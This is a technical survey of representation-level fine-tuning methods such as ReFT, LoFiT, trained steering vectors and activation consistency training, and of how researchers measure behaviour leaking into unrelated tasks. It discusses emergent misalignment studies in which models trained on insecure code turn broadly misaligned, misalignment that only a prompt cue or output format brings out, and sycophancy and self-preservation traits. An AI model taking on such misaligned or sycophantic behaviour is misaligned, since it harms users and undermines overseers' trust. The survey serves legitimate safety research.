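# Representation-level fine-tuning and the spread of trained behaviour to other tasks

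## Fine-tuning, hidden representations and how leakage is measured

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already been trained on general text. A developer collects a few hundred or a few thousand examples of a task and adjusts the model until its answers resemble them. Companies do this to get a house style, better code in one framework, or fewer needless refusals. The model's answers to prompts unrelated to the task often change too. This unrequested change is called leakage, or spillover in some papers.

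Representation-level fine-tuning is a loose family of methods that act on the vectors a model computes internally, whereas ordinary fine-tuning works only with example text and weights. These methods are appealing partly because of the hope that a behaviour learned in a small, known part of the model will stay there. Whether it does is an empirical question, and measuring it is surprisingly difficult.

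### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer usually has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

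The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden representation. A layer does not overwrite it. The layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector arriving at layer $l$, and $f_l$ is what that layer computes from it and from the vectors of earlier tokens. The running sum is called the residual stream. Anything added at layer 10 is still in the sum at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it, so even a tiny edit to the residual stream can affect most of the computation that follows.

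A hidden representation is also a point in a space with thousands of axes. A direction in that space usually combines many of the listed numbers, and several directions together span a subspace. Models encode many concepts as directions. If $v$ is a direction of length one for French text, the product $h \cdot v$ measures how strongly the representation $h$ points towards French, and adding a positive multiple of $v$ to $h$ pushes the model towards writing French. A fixed vector added in this way is called a steering vector.

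### Training on output tokens, and LoRA

In supervised fine-tuning each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a desired response, the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

which is large whenever the model gave a desired token a low probability. The training program works out how a small change in each trainable number would affect $L$, nudges them all in the helpful direction, and repeats with the next batch. The sum usually runs over the response only; Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, for instance, mask out the user's words and everything else that precedes the assistant's answer.

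This loss covers only the training examples, but the same weights process every prompt. Two settings of the weights that predict the training tokens equally well get the same loss, even if they behave very differently on other prompts. Leakage can occur because the loss does not penalise changes in behaviour on those other prompts.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which is expensive. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

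$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrix $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the addition. If $W$ is a square matrix of width 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an addition of rank 32 holds about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. The addition can change the output of that matrix only within a subspace of at most 32 dimensions. Work on leakage commonly uses rank 32 with $\alpha = 64$. LoRA restricts the weight change at each matrix, and the restricted changes at dozens of layers add up in the residual stream.

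### The insecure-code experiment

The usual test case for leakage is emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful or flawed task. The finding first circulated as a preprint in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) then published it in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks, each of which paired a request for ordinary programming help with a response containing code with a security hole and no comment or warning.

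The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out coding prompts, while the original GPT-4o rarely did. Unexpectedly, it also gave some misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, what someone bored might try, and how to deal with an unwanted husband. Some answers described AIs enslaving humans, and one suggested a hitman. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

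A model trained in the same way on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user's requests openly asked for vulnerable code, for example for a computer security class. The response tokens were the same in both insecure-code datasets, so the code alone cannot explain the leak. Betley and colleagues suspect that the leak depends on the assistant's intent, as implied by the training data.

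Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that models trained on the security-class dataset still write insecure code. They did learn the task, so the control is roughly fair in that respect. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) used the same dataset with GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment* and found significant misalignment when the evaluation prompts stated that the task was for educational purposes. The dataset's classroom framing had kept the misalignment from appearing on the standard questions, but a cue in the prompt could still elicit some of it.

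Fine-tuning on insecure code does not reliably cause misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained twelve open models on it, each with two random seeds. Only two models became misaligned under both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. According to follow-up work that Betley and colleagues review, datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips are more effective, with misalignment rates of up to 40% and effects in models as small as half a billion parameters. This makes the advice datasets more practical for studying hidden representations.

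Betley and colleagues suggest that one internal feature may drive many harmful behaviours, so that training a model to write insecure code strengthens the feature and, with it, the other behaviours. They cite earlier work in which researchers controlled whether a model refuses requests through a single direction in the residual stream. If misalignment works similarly, a method that acts on directions would have a specific direction to target.

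### Three meanings of "representation-level"

All fine-tuning changes hidden representations, since a model whose internal vectors stayed the same at every layer would give the same answers. So the label "representation-level" has to mean something narrower, and people use it for three different things.

Some methods freeze the model's weights and train a small function that edits hidden representations at chosen layers and token positions. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) works this way, typically with edits confined to a low-dimensional subspace, and so do trained steering vectors. ReFT still uses the ordinary loss on output tokens, with no term that specifies what the hidden representations should be, so training can produce any edit that gets the tokens right.

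Other methods compute the loss on the hidden representations, and the developer specifies where those vectors should move. For example, the loss might push them towards a chosen vector on harmful prompts and keep them close to the original model's vectors on harmless ones. These methods can train the full weights or a LoRA addition, and they don't need an editing function.

The remaining methods train weights on output tokens as usual but also constrain the hidden representations. They may remove a direction from the residual stream throughout training, or penalise drift from the original model's representations. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compares one such drift penalty, LDIFS, with defences that don't constrain representations, such as mixing safe examples into the data.

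A drift penalty is technically also a loss on hidden representations, so the line between a constraint and a training target is not entirely sharp. A workable test is to imagine removing the hidden-state term. The term is a constraint if the model would still learn the task from the output tokens, and the target if the model would learn nothing.

A ReFT experiment restricts what can change during training, a hidden-state loss changes the training objective, and a constraint rules out certain changes. A developer can combine these methods, but a good result for one is fairly weak evidence for the others.

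### Leakage and the matched comparison

Write $r_b(M, P)$ for the rate at which model $M$ shows behaviour $b$ on a set of prompts $P$. Let $M'$ be the fine-tuned version of $M$. Its in-domain rate is its rate on prompts like the training data, and its off-target rate is its rate on other prompts. Leakage is the change on those other prompts:

$$r_b(M', P_{\text{out}}) - r_b(M, P_{\text{out}})$$

The subtraction is needed because the original model may already misbehave sometimes. Domingues and colleagues also divide by $1 - r_b(M, P_{\text{out}})$, the most the rate could rise, because a rate that starts at 50% cannot rise as far as one that starts at zero.

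To measure leakage, researchers have to decide which test items fall outside the training topic. A request for malware is off-topic for a model trained on bad medical advice but on-topic for one trained on insecure code. Domingues and colleagues sort their 3,202 test items into 15 subject areas and drop every item that shares a subject with the training data. Researchers also have to choose a baseline. Schreiber and Goldstein subtract the rate of a model trained on secure code instead of the rate of the original model, which removes the damage that any fine-tuning on code would have done.

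Any fine-tuning method that instils the trained behaviour more weakly will look well localised if people look only at how often the behaviour appears on unrelated prompts. Suppose Anna trains a model with ordinary LoRA on a flawed task, and it shows the trained behaviour on 80% of in-domain prompts and 20% of unrelated ones. Ben trains the same starting model with a method that changes a single layer, and his model shows the behaviour on 30% of in-domain prompts and 3% of unrelated ones. Anna then tests a copy saved earlier in her training, when the in-domain rate was also 30%, and finds the behaviour on 3% of unrelated prompts. At the same in-domain rate, the behaviour spreads equally under both methods, so Ben's model had a lower rate on unrelated prompts because it had learned less.

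Dividing the off-target rate by the in-domain rate does not make the comparison fair. Anna's final ratio is 0.25 and Ben's is 0.10, but Anna's own run passed through 0.10 earlier in training. Ben's method would have the advantage if its off-target rate were 3% and Anna's saved copy, at the same in-domain rate, had an off-target rate of, say, 10%. A matched comparison like this looks at off-target rates between methods that reach the same in-domain rate. It requires saving checkpoints, or varying the number of steps or the strength of the intervention, until the in-domain rates agree.

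This confound appears in actual training runs. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, plotted training loss against misalignment for several models and datasets and found that misalignment mostly grows as the loss falls. They also tried different learning-rate schedules on one dataset to find a run that fitted the data at least as well but stayed better aligned. The differences they found were small and shrank as they sampled more evaluation answers.

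A low leakage figure is hard to interpret alone. Domingues and colleagues report that Qwen3.8-27B barely changed across thirteen harmful datasets, with an average normalised shift of 0.001. They suggest that its unusual architecture may be responsible, because LoRA left the token-mixing components of 48 of its 64 layers untouched. The small shift could mean that the trained behaviour stayed confined to its training domain, or that the model learned less from the training data. The LoRA additions did converge, but convergence does not show how often the model produces the trained behaviour in-domain.

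Matching can also mislead when task skill is near its ceiling. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had fully learned the coding skill by step 8 of 40, and misalignment appeared only afterwards. A comparison matched at full task skill could therefore pair an aligned checkpoint with a badly misaligned one from the same run. It is safer to match below the ceiling, or to match on training loss as well. It is not settled how general this late onset is. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned 93% of the task on average before misalignment began, and they recommend stopping early. Betley and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model kept improving at the task after misalignment had begun, and they doubted that early stopping would help.

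### How much spills over between traits

Emergent misalignment is a dramatic case, and we can learn little from it about how much training a model on an ordinary trait changes its other traits. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured this effect across 24 propensities, including sycophancy, power-seeking, cooperation and care for the user. They pushed a model towards one trait at a time and then scored it on all 24. They used four methods to push the model: a system prompt (a standing instruction), eight worked examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that here rewarded the trait directly.

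A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100. Hunter and colleagues converted the scores to a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0 and 100, and averaged them over the test prompts. They then divided by each trait's spread so that all traits share a unit. The on-target effect is the change in the target trait. The off-target effect is the average size of the change, up or down, in the other 23 traits. They discarded runs that changed the target trait by less than 0.2 units.

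Over the 237 remaining runs, the median ratio of off-target to on-target effect was 0.27, so a run that moved its own trait by two units would typically move the average other trait by about half a unit. Runs with larger on-target effects also tended to have larger off-target effects, with a rank correlation of 0.45, which makes unmatched comparisons misleading. However, this correlation is across different traits and methods, so it does not show how leakage grows as one behaviour gets stronger.

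Both figures pool prompting with fine-tuning, but the pattern holds when the two are separated. In every subgroup, the ratio stays between 0.20 and 0.31 and the correlation between 0.33 and 0.54. This slightly weakens the case for confinement, because a system prompt changes no weights and its effects still spread to other traits in about the same proportion. Some of the spread presumably reflects how the traits are related in the model, regardless of where the training acts.

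Some leakage has nothing to do with the trained trait. Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned on neutral data meant to teach no particular trait, and in Qwen3.5-9B this moved traits about half as far as typical spillover did. In an earlier version of the experiment, they compared hidden representations before and after training on each trait and found that a single shared direction made up roughly half of every shift. A confinement method that reduced only this general drift would score well on leakage without localising the trained trait.

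The ratio of 0.27 may not hold in other experiments. Some pairs of traits, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, are so close that a shift in one when the other is trained hardly counts as leakage. The written examples also carry traces of several traits at once, and each run used only one random seed. An average can also hide large individual effects. For example, fine-tuning a model to claim sentience raised its self-preservation score by 1.10 units.

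### What the off-target rate depends on

The 20% rate for GPT-4o comes from eight questions that the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions the researchers had registered in advance.

Prompt length also affects measured leakage. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examines disagreement over whether mixing harmless examples into the training data prevents emergent misalignment. In experiments on Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, no single property of the mixed-in data explained why results differed. Much of the difference came from the evaluation. The standard questions are short, and lengthening them substantially shifted the measured misalignment at both sizes. Prompt length could therefore make a defence look stronger or weaker than it is, and could similarly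 distort evidence that a layer or subspace keeps a behaviour from spreading.

Format can have an even larger effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat. The model's misalignment rate was below 0.4% on the standard questions, but 25.0% when a system prompt told it to write its answers as Python strings. If a localisation method had left a model in this state, a test using only the standard questions would have wrongly counted the method as a success.

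Betley and colleagues use GPT-4o to score answers for alignment and coherence. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, an answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 out of 100, and is excluded if its coherence score is below 50. Fine-tuning that makes a model less coherent therefore leaves fewer answers to count, and those may not be typical. Domingues and colleagues found that coherence fell in all eight models they tested, by as much as 26.5 percentage points.

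Even a carefully measured rate doesn't show which kinds of misbehaviour a model has learned. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates on the original eight questions, and scored each model separately on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. In 68% of the pairs, the scores for at least one kind differed by more than 0.20 on their normalised scale, and the widest gap was most often in deception. Two training methods could therefore have the same in-domain results and the same rate on the standard off-target questions, but cause leakage into quite different behaviours.

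## How representation fine-tuning edits hidden states

The editing function that ReFT trains comes from interpretability research, where people edit hidden representations to find out what they encode.

### Swapping part of a representation

A researcher who suspects that part of a network stores whether a sentence's subject is plural can test this with an interchange intervention. She runs the network on one sentence, the source, and records the values in that part. Then she runs it on another sentence, the base, and overwrites the same part with the recorded values. If she is right, the output should change as though the base sentence's subject had been made singular or plural to match the source's, with nothing else changed. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

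It is hard to know which part to swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the neurons sum to more than 1.8. On the input (0, 1), the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94. On (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, just above the threshold.

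Next, we use (0, 1) as the base and copy the first neuron's value from (1, 1). If that neuron stored the first input, the output should switch to "true". But the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays "false". If we instead undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate again, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28 and the output is "true". The network therefore stores the first input separately, but along a direction that mixes both neurons.

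Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find the right rotation, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. The researcher supplies pairs of base and source inputs, along with the output her hypothesis predicts after each swap. The search then adjusts the rotation so that the network gives those outputs as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching (another name for interchange interventions) in a transformed basis.

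The swap itself is one line of algebra:

$$h' = h + R^{\top}(Rs - Rh)$$

Here $h$ is the base's hidden representation, a vector of $d$ numbers, and $s$ is the source's. The $r$ rows of the matrix $R$ are $d$-dimensional unit vectors at right angles to each other, and they span the subspace. $Rh$ gives the $r$ coordinates of $h$ inside that subspace, and $R^{\top}$ turns $r$ coordinates back into a vector of $d$ numbers. The formula replaces the base's component in the subspace with the source's and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged.

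Geiger and colleagues found subspaces with 100% interchange accuracy in two models. One of these subspaces, in a fine-tuned language model, appeared to encode whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer analysis showed that it encoded the identities of the two words instead of the relation between them. Perfect interchange accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a subspace contains only the concept the researcher had in mind.

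*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the search to Alpaca, an instruction-tuned language model, by also learning the size of the subspace, which researchers had previously found by trial and error. However, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) note in *From Weights to Activations* that some claims about such alignments become vacuous if the map can be nonlinear.

### From the swap to LoReFT

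An interchange intervention needs a source input to copy from. *ReFT* (2024) introduced a version that learns what to write instead. Low-rank linear subspace ReFT, or LoReFT, replaces the source's coordinates $Rs$ with a learned function of the current representation:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

$W$ is another matrix with $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $b$ is a list of $r$ numbers. Training sets $R$, $W$ and $b$. The rows of $R$ must stay orthonormal, but those of $W$ need not be.

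Multiplying both sides by $R$ shows what the edit does. Since the rows of $R$ are orthonormal, $RR^{\top}$ is the identity matrix, so

$$R\,\Phi(h) = Rh + (Wh + b - Rh) = Wh + b$$

The edit replaces the coordinates of $h$ inside the subspace with $Wh + b$ and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. Because $W$ acts on the whole of $h$, the new coordinates can depend on information from anywhere in the representation.

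For example, in three dimensions, let $R = (1,0,0)$, $W = (0,1,0)$ and $b = 0.5$, so the edit sets the first coordinate to the second coordinate plus 0.5. For $h = (2,1,0)$, $Rh$ is 2 and $Wh + b$ is 1.5. Subtracting $Rh$ from $Wh + b$ gives −0.5, which $R^{\top}$ places on the first axis, so the edited vector is $(1.5, 1, 0)$. Applying the edit again changes nothing, because the first coordinate already equals the second plus 0.5.

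A steering vector of $(-0.5, 0, 0)$ would also turn $(2,1,0)$ into $(1.5,1,0)$, but it would turn $(1.5,1,0)$ into $(1,1,0)$ because it adds the same amount to every representation. LoReFT can change one representation a lot and another not at all, so it could in principle leave the representations of unrelated prompts unchanged.

*ReFT* also describes a simpler version, DiReFT, which drops both the orthonormal rows and the subtraction of $Rh$:

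$$\Phi(h) = h + W_2^{\top}(W_1 h + b)$$

DiReFT is close to LoRA applied directly to the hidden representation. If $W_1 = 0$, it adds the same vector to every hidden representation it edits, so a steering vector is a special case of DiReFT.

LoReFT and DiReFT can represent exactly the same edits at any given rank. A LoReFT edit takes the DiReFT form with $W_2 = R$ and $W_1 = W - R$. For the reverse, $W_2^{\top}$ factors into $R^{\top}M$, where $R$ has orthonormal rows and $M$ is an $r \times r$ matrix, which gives a LoReFT edit with $W = MW_1 + R$ and bias $Mb$. The two differ only in how training updates the edit. DiReFT trains faster, and *ReFT* reports slightly lower scores for it on most of the paper's benchmarks.

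### Where the edit runs, and how many numbers it trains

*ReFT* defines an intervention as a function $\Phi$, a set of token positions $P$ and a layer $l$. After layer $l$ computes its hidden representations, the intervention replaces each representation $h$ at the positions in $P$ with $\Phi(h)$ and leaves the other positions unchanged. A model can have several interventions, as long as no two edit the same position at the same layer.

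The original method edits the hidden states of the first few and last few tokens of the prompt. The developer chooses how many tokens to edit, at which layers, and whether all positions at a layer share one function or each has its own. Because the method edits a fixed number of tokens counted from the ends, it works on prompts of any length, and the computation needed for the edit does not grow with the prompt.

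With $d = 4{,}096$ and rank 4, $R$ and $W$ have 16,384 numbers each and $b$ has 4, so each intervention has 32,772, or about 0.0005% of a model with 7 billion parameters. A rank-4 LoRA addition to a single square matrix of the same width has 32,768, so one ReFT intervention is almost the same size as one LoRA addition. ReFT typically trains far fewer numbers in total because it acts in fewer places, whereas developers often attach LoRA to several matrices in every layer.

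### One training step

In an example with a single intervention at layer 15, on the last token of the prompt, the training software feeds the model a prompt followed by the desired response, with the model's weights frozen. Layers 1 to 15 compute as usual. The software then replaces the last prompt token's vector with $\Phi(h)$ and passes all the vectors on to layer 16. From layer 16 on, attention can carry information from the edited vector into the vectors of the response tokens.

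At the end, the software computes the ordinary supervised loss on the response tokens.

Next, the software works backwards from the loss. It doesn't change the frozen layers, but it uses their weights to calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in the edited vector. Call this gradient $g$, a list of $d$ numbers, and write $u = Wh + b - Rh$ for the correction inside the subspace. The chain rule then gives

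$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = Rg, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = (Rg)h^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial R} = u g^{\top} - (Rg)h^{\top}$$

The gradients for $W$ and $b$ depend on $g$ only through $Rg$, the part of $g$ that lies inside the subspace. The gradient for $R$ depends on all of $g$, so training can turn the subspace towards directions that reduce the loss. For each batch, the software adds up these gradients and updates $R$, $W$ and $b$, keeping the rows of $R$ orthonormal.

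In distributed alignment search, a researcher has a hypothesis about a particular concept and searches for a subspace that behaves as the hypothesis predicts. LoReFT, by contrast, uses only the token loss, which does not distinguish an edit towards a narrow medical error from one towards general carelessness if both fit the training tokens equally well. LoReFT limits the number of directions it changes, but nothing in it makes those directions specific to the task.

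### What the edit confines

The edit directly changes one layer at a few positions, in at most $r$ of the $d$ dimensions. Given the same tokens, all earlier layers compute exactly what they did before.

The next layer usually responds non-linearly to the edited vector, so a difference that began in four dimensions can spread to many more. Attention can also carry it to other tokens. *ReFT* says that the effect of an edit may emerge only in these later computations, and suggests that the method may work by creating new causal pathways in the model or changing the strength of existing ones.

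The edit also runs on every prompt unless the developer adds a way to switch it off. It applies to the first and last tokens, which all prompts have, so an edit trained on code also acts on a request for a recipe. It leaves the hidden states for that request unchanged only if $Wh + b = Rh$ at the edited positions, and the training loss does not enforce this for recipes. Plain LoReFT can also change hidden states along directions that matter for safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) points out that the formula does not prevent movement inside a subspace related to refusal.

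*ReFT* provides some evidence that a low-rank edit can change behaviour across a huge range of prompts. It used LoReFT to train Llama-2 7B, a base model trained only to continue text, on instruction data. The number of trained parameters was equal to 0.0039% of the model's own, about the size of eight rank-4 interventions. This was enough to make the model follow instructions in general, which was the aim of the training.

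Ostermann and colleagues compare adaptation methods and rate steering methods above LoRA on specificity, by which they mean targeted improvement with little spillover into unrelated behaviour. For ReFT, this rating is a judgement based on the method's design, and confirming it would require leakage tests.

### The 2024 benchmark results

*ReFT* tested the method on models ranging from RoBERTa-base, with 125 million parameters, to LLaMA with 13 billion. The tasks were commonsense questions, arithmetic word problems, open-ended instructions, and GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Overall, LoReFT trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. The table gives some of the results. The instruction score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, and the other scores are averages over several datasets.

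| Task and model | LoRA: share trained | LoRA: score | LoReFT: share trained | LoReFT: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, LLaMA-7B | 0.826% | 74.7 | 0.031% | 80.2 |
| Commonsense, Llama-3 8B | 0.700% | 80.8 | 0.026% | 86.6 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-7B | 0.826% | 46.9 | 0.031% | 42.6 |
| Arithmetic, LLaMA-13B | 0.670% | 51.1 | 0.025% | 49.6 |
| Instructions, Llama-2 7B | 0.1245% | 81.5 | 0.0039% | 85.6 |
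| GLUE, RoBERTa-large | 0.225% | 88.1 | 0.014% | 88.2 |

LoReFT did well on commonsense questions and instruction following but fell behind on arithmetic, where the model has to write out its reasoning before it answers. *ReFT* suggests that the edit's effect may weaken over long outputs, and that these tasks are also harder. The LoRA scores come from earlier papers rather than new runs alongside LoReFT.

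These models are old now, and the results matter here mainly because people cite them as evidence that representation edits are precise. The tests measure how well a model performs the kind of task it was trained on, not unwanted changes in how it performs other tasks. A LoReFT model's trained behaviour could therefore have spread to other tasks more than its LoRA counterpart's did, and the model would still have received the same scores.

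### Offsets on a few attention heads

ReFT treats the choice of layers as a setting to tune. *LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) adds a step that chooses the sites for each task, and it edits attention heads instead of whole layers. The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head produces a short vector, and the layer combines these vectors before adding the result to the residual stream.

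The LoFiT method has two steps. First, it gives every head in the model a trainable list of scaling factors $A$, which changes the head's output $z$ to $(1 + A) \odot z$, where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Training uses the ordinary task loss plus a penalty that pushes the factors towards zero. LoFiT then selects the heads with the largest factors. In the second step, it discards the scaling factors and trains one fixed offset $v$ for each selected head, so that $z$ becomes $z + v$. The finished model adds these offsets at every token, including the tokens it generates.

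Yin and colleagues used at most 500 training examples per task. They tested on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), reasoning from an altered fact (MQuAKE) and puzzles about family relationships (CLUTRR). With offsets on 3% of heads (32 heads in Llama 2-7B), the average score rose from 38.8 to 74.3. Two methods that compute their vectors without training them reached 46.4 and 53.8. Choosing heads for the task generally worked better than picking them at random.

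When LoFiT modified 10% of attention heads in Llama 2-7B, it trained about 12,000 parameters and averaged 74.1 on the same tasks. LoRA averaged 72.6 with 4.2 million parameters, and ReFT averaged 70.5 with 2.1 million, so ReFT's lead over LoRA did not hold in this small-data setting. On a second group of tasks, covering commonsense and mathematics, LoFiT scored 60.7, slightly below LoRA's 62.0.

In a small test of side effects, Yin and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA, then tested it on three unrelated sets of questions. The original model averaged 60.0 on these, the LoFiT model 60.5 and the LoRA model 58.8. LoFiT also scored higher on TruthfulQA itself, with 54.5 against LoRA's 51.3 on the stricter measure, so it had not preserved the other skills by learning less. This is close to a matched comparison, and the result is encouraging. But the differences are small, they come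 from one model trained on one dataset, and LoRA was slightly ahead on one of the three unrelated tests. The tests also measure knowledge, and a model can keep all its knowledge while its behaviour changes considerably.

### Trained steering vectors

A steering vector is the simplest edit. It changes the hidden state $h$ to $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Researchers often calculate $v$ by subtracting the average representation of one set of prompts from that of another, but they can also train it on response tokens, as they would a ReFT edit. A steering vector is usually added at a single layer, to every token in the prompt and response.

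The strength $\alpha$ is hard to set because the vector $v$ does little when $\alpha$ is too low, and the text becomes incoherent when it is too high. In earlier work, researchers trained $v$ and then picked the best $\alpha$ for each vector by generating hundreds of responses. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train the two together in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*. Their analysis of very wide models suggests that the learning rate for $\alpha$ should grow with the square root of the model's width, while the rate for $v$ should shrink by the same factor. Otherwise, one changes much faster than the other during training, or training becomes unstable.

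They also tried applying the vector to only a few prompt tokens, and two at the start and two at the end worked best. On AxBench, which tests how well a model can work a given concept into its answers while still following the instruction, these prompt-only vectors scored 0.76 out of 2 with Gemma-2-2B and 0.86 with Gemma-2-9B. Vectors on all tokens scored 0.74 and 0.82, and rank-4 LoReFT scored 0.70 and 0.78. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.70 with the smaller model but 1.08 with the larger one, higher than every trained method.

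Bao and colleagues then kept the vectors active while the models solved arithmetic problems. The steering score, again out of 2, measures how well the concept appears in fluent and relevant answers to those problems.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Accuracy, concept requested in the prompt | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
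| Accuracy, vector on all tokens | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Accuracy, vector on four prompt tokens | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| Steering score, vector on all tokens | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Steering score, vector on four prompt tokens | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.04 |

Applying the vector to all tokens almost eliminated the models' ability to do arithmetic, even though the vector is one direction at one layer. Restricting it to four prompt tokens preserved much of the accuracy. In the two Gemma models, some of this gain may reflect weaker steering, since the prompts were about a thousand tokens long and the concept was expressed less well. The Qwen result is more convincing because the prompt-only vector scored higher on steering and damaged arithmetic far less, though accuracy still fell by almost 19 percentage points.

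### Editing the whole prompt, but not the response

*PreFT* (Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues, 2026) also confines training to the prompt, but does so to make models cheaper to serve. A company might want a separate adapter (a small trained addition to the model) for each customer. The model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, but it generates the response one token at a time, and loading many different adapters at each step is slow. PreFT applies a LoRA or DiReFT adapter to every prompt token and drops it before generation. With 512 adapters on Llama 3.1 70B, the DiReFT version processed 1.9 times as many tokens per second as ordinary LoRA.

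The edit can still influence the response because the model stores intermediate results from the prompt, called the key-value cache, and its attention layers use them for every new token. Prompt-only steering vectors work the same way.

Prompt-only adapters perform modestly worse. At equal size, they had a higher loss on held-out examples, though raising the rank reduced the loss with almost no effect on speed. After supervised fine-tuning, Lanpouthakoun and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on downstream tests overall ($p = 0.083$). This result may slightly understate the gap, as the prompt-only version scored lower in seven of eight comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter model. Under reinforcement learning, it scored about two points lower on average, a statistically significant difference.

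Lanpouthakoun and colleagues expected the effect of a prompt-only adapter to fade as the response got longer, and tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B to write texts of a requested length. The effect of prompt-only LoRA did not fade, and it followed the requested lengths as well as ordinary LoRA. Prompt-only DiReFT unexpectedly wrote long texts whatever the requested length, and on most requests for 2,000 tokens or more it continued until it reached the limit of 32,000. DiReFT applied to all tokens did not have this problem. The researchers leave the cause to future work.

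## Training against hidden-state targets instead of output tokens

ReFT and trained steering vectors limit where a model can change, but they are trained only on the desired text. With a hidden-state loss, the developer instead sets targets for some of the model's internal vectors, and training can change the weights in any way that produces them.

Nobody can write out thousands of numbers by hand for each token, so the developer needs another source of target vectors. The targets usually come from the same model before training, run on a different prompt.

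### Activation consistency training

Language models often answer a plain question correctly but get it wrong when the user suggests a wrong answer, which is a form of sycophancy. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) train a model so that its activations on the misleading version of a question match its own activations on the plain version. They call this activation consistency training (ACT).

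Suppose the clean prompt is "What is the capital of Australia? (A) Canberra (B) Sydney", and the wrapped prompt puts "I think it's B" in front of it. The question's tokens are identical in both prompts, but their hidden representations differ because attention brings in information from the user's suggestion.

The training software first runs the original model on the clean prompt and records the residual stream at every layer. It then runs the model being trained on the wrapped prompt and compares the two sets of vectors:

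$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \frac{1}{N\,|T|}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\sum_{t \in T} \left\lVert h_{l,t}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h^{0}_{l,t}(x_{\text{clean}}) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of layers, and $T$ is the longest run of tokens that both prompts end with, in this case the question. The superscript 0 marks the original model, whose vectors stay constant during training. The gradient pushes each wrapped vector directly towards its clean counterpart. Irpan and colleagues first tried matching all token positions, but training became unstable.

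The loss covers only prompt tokens, so the model never trains on any answer. The method relies on the assumption that if the model's internal state matches its state on the clean prompt, it will also respond as it would to that prompt.

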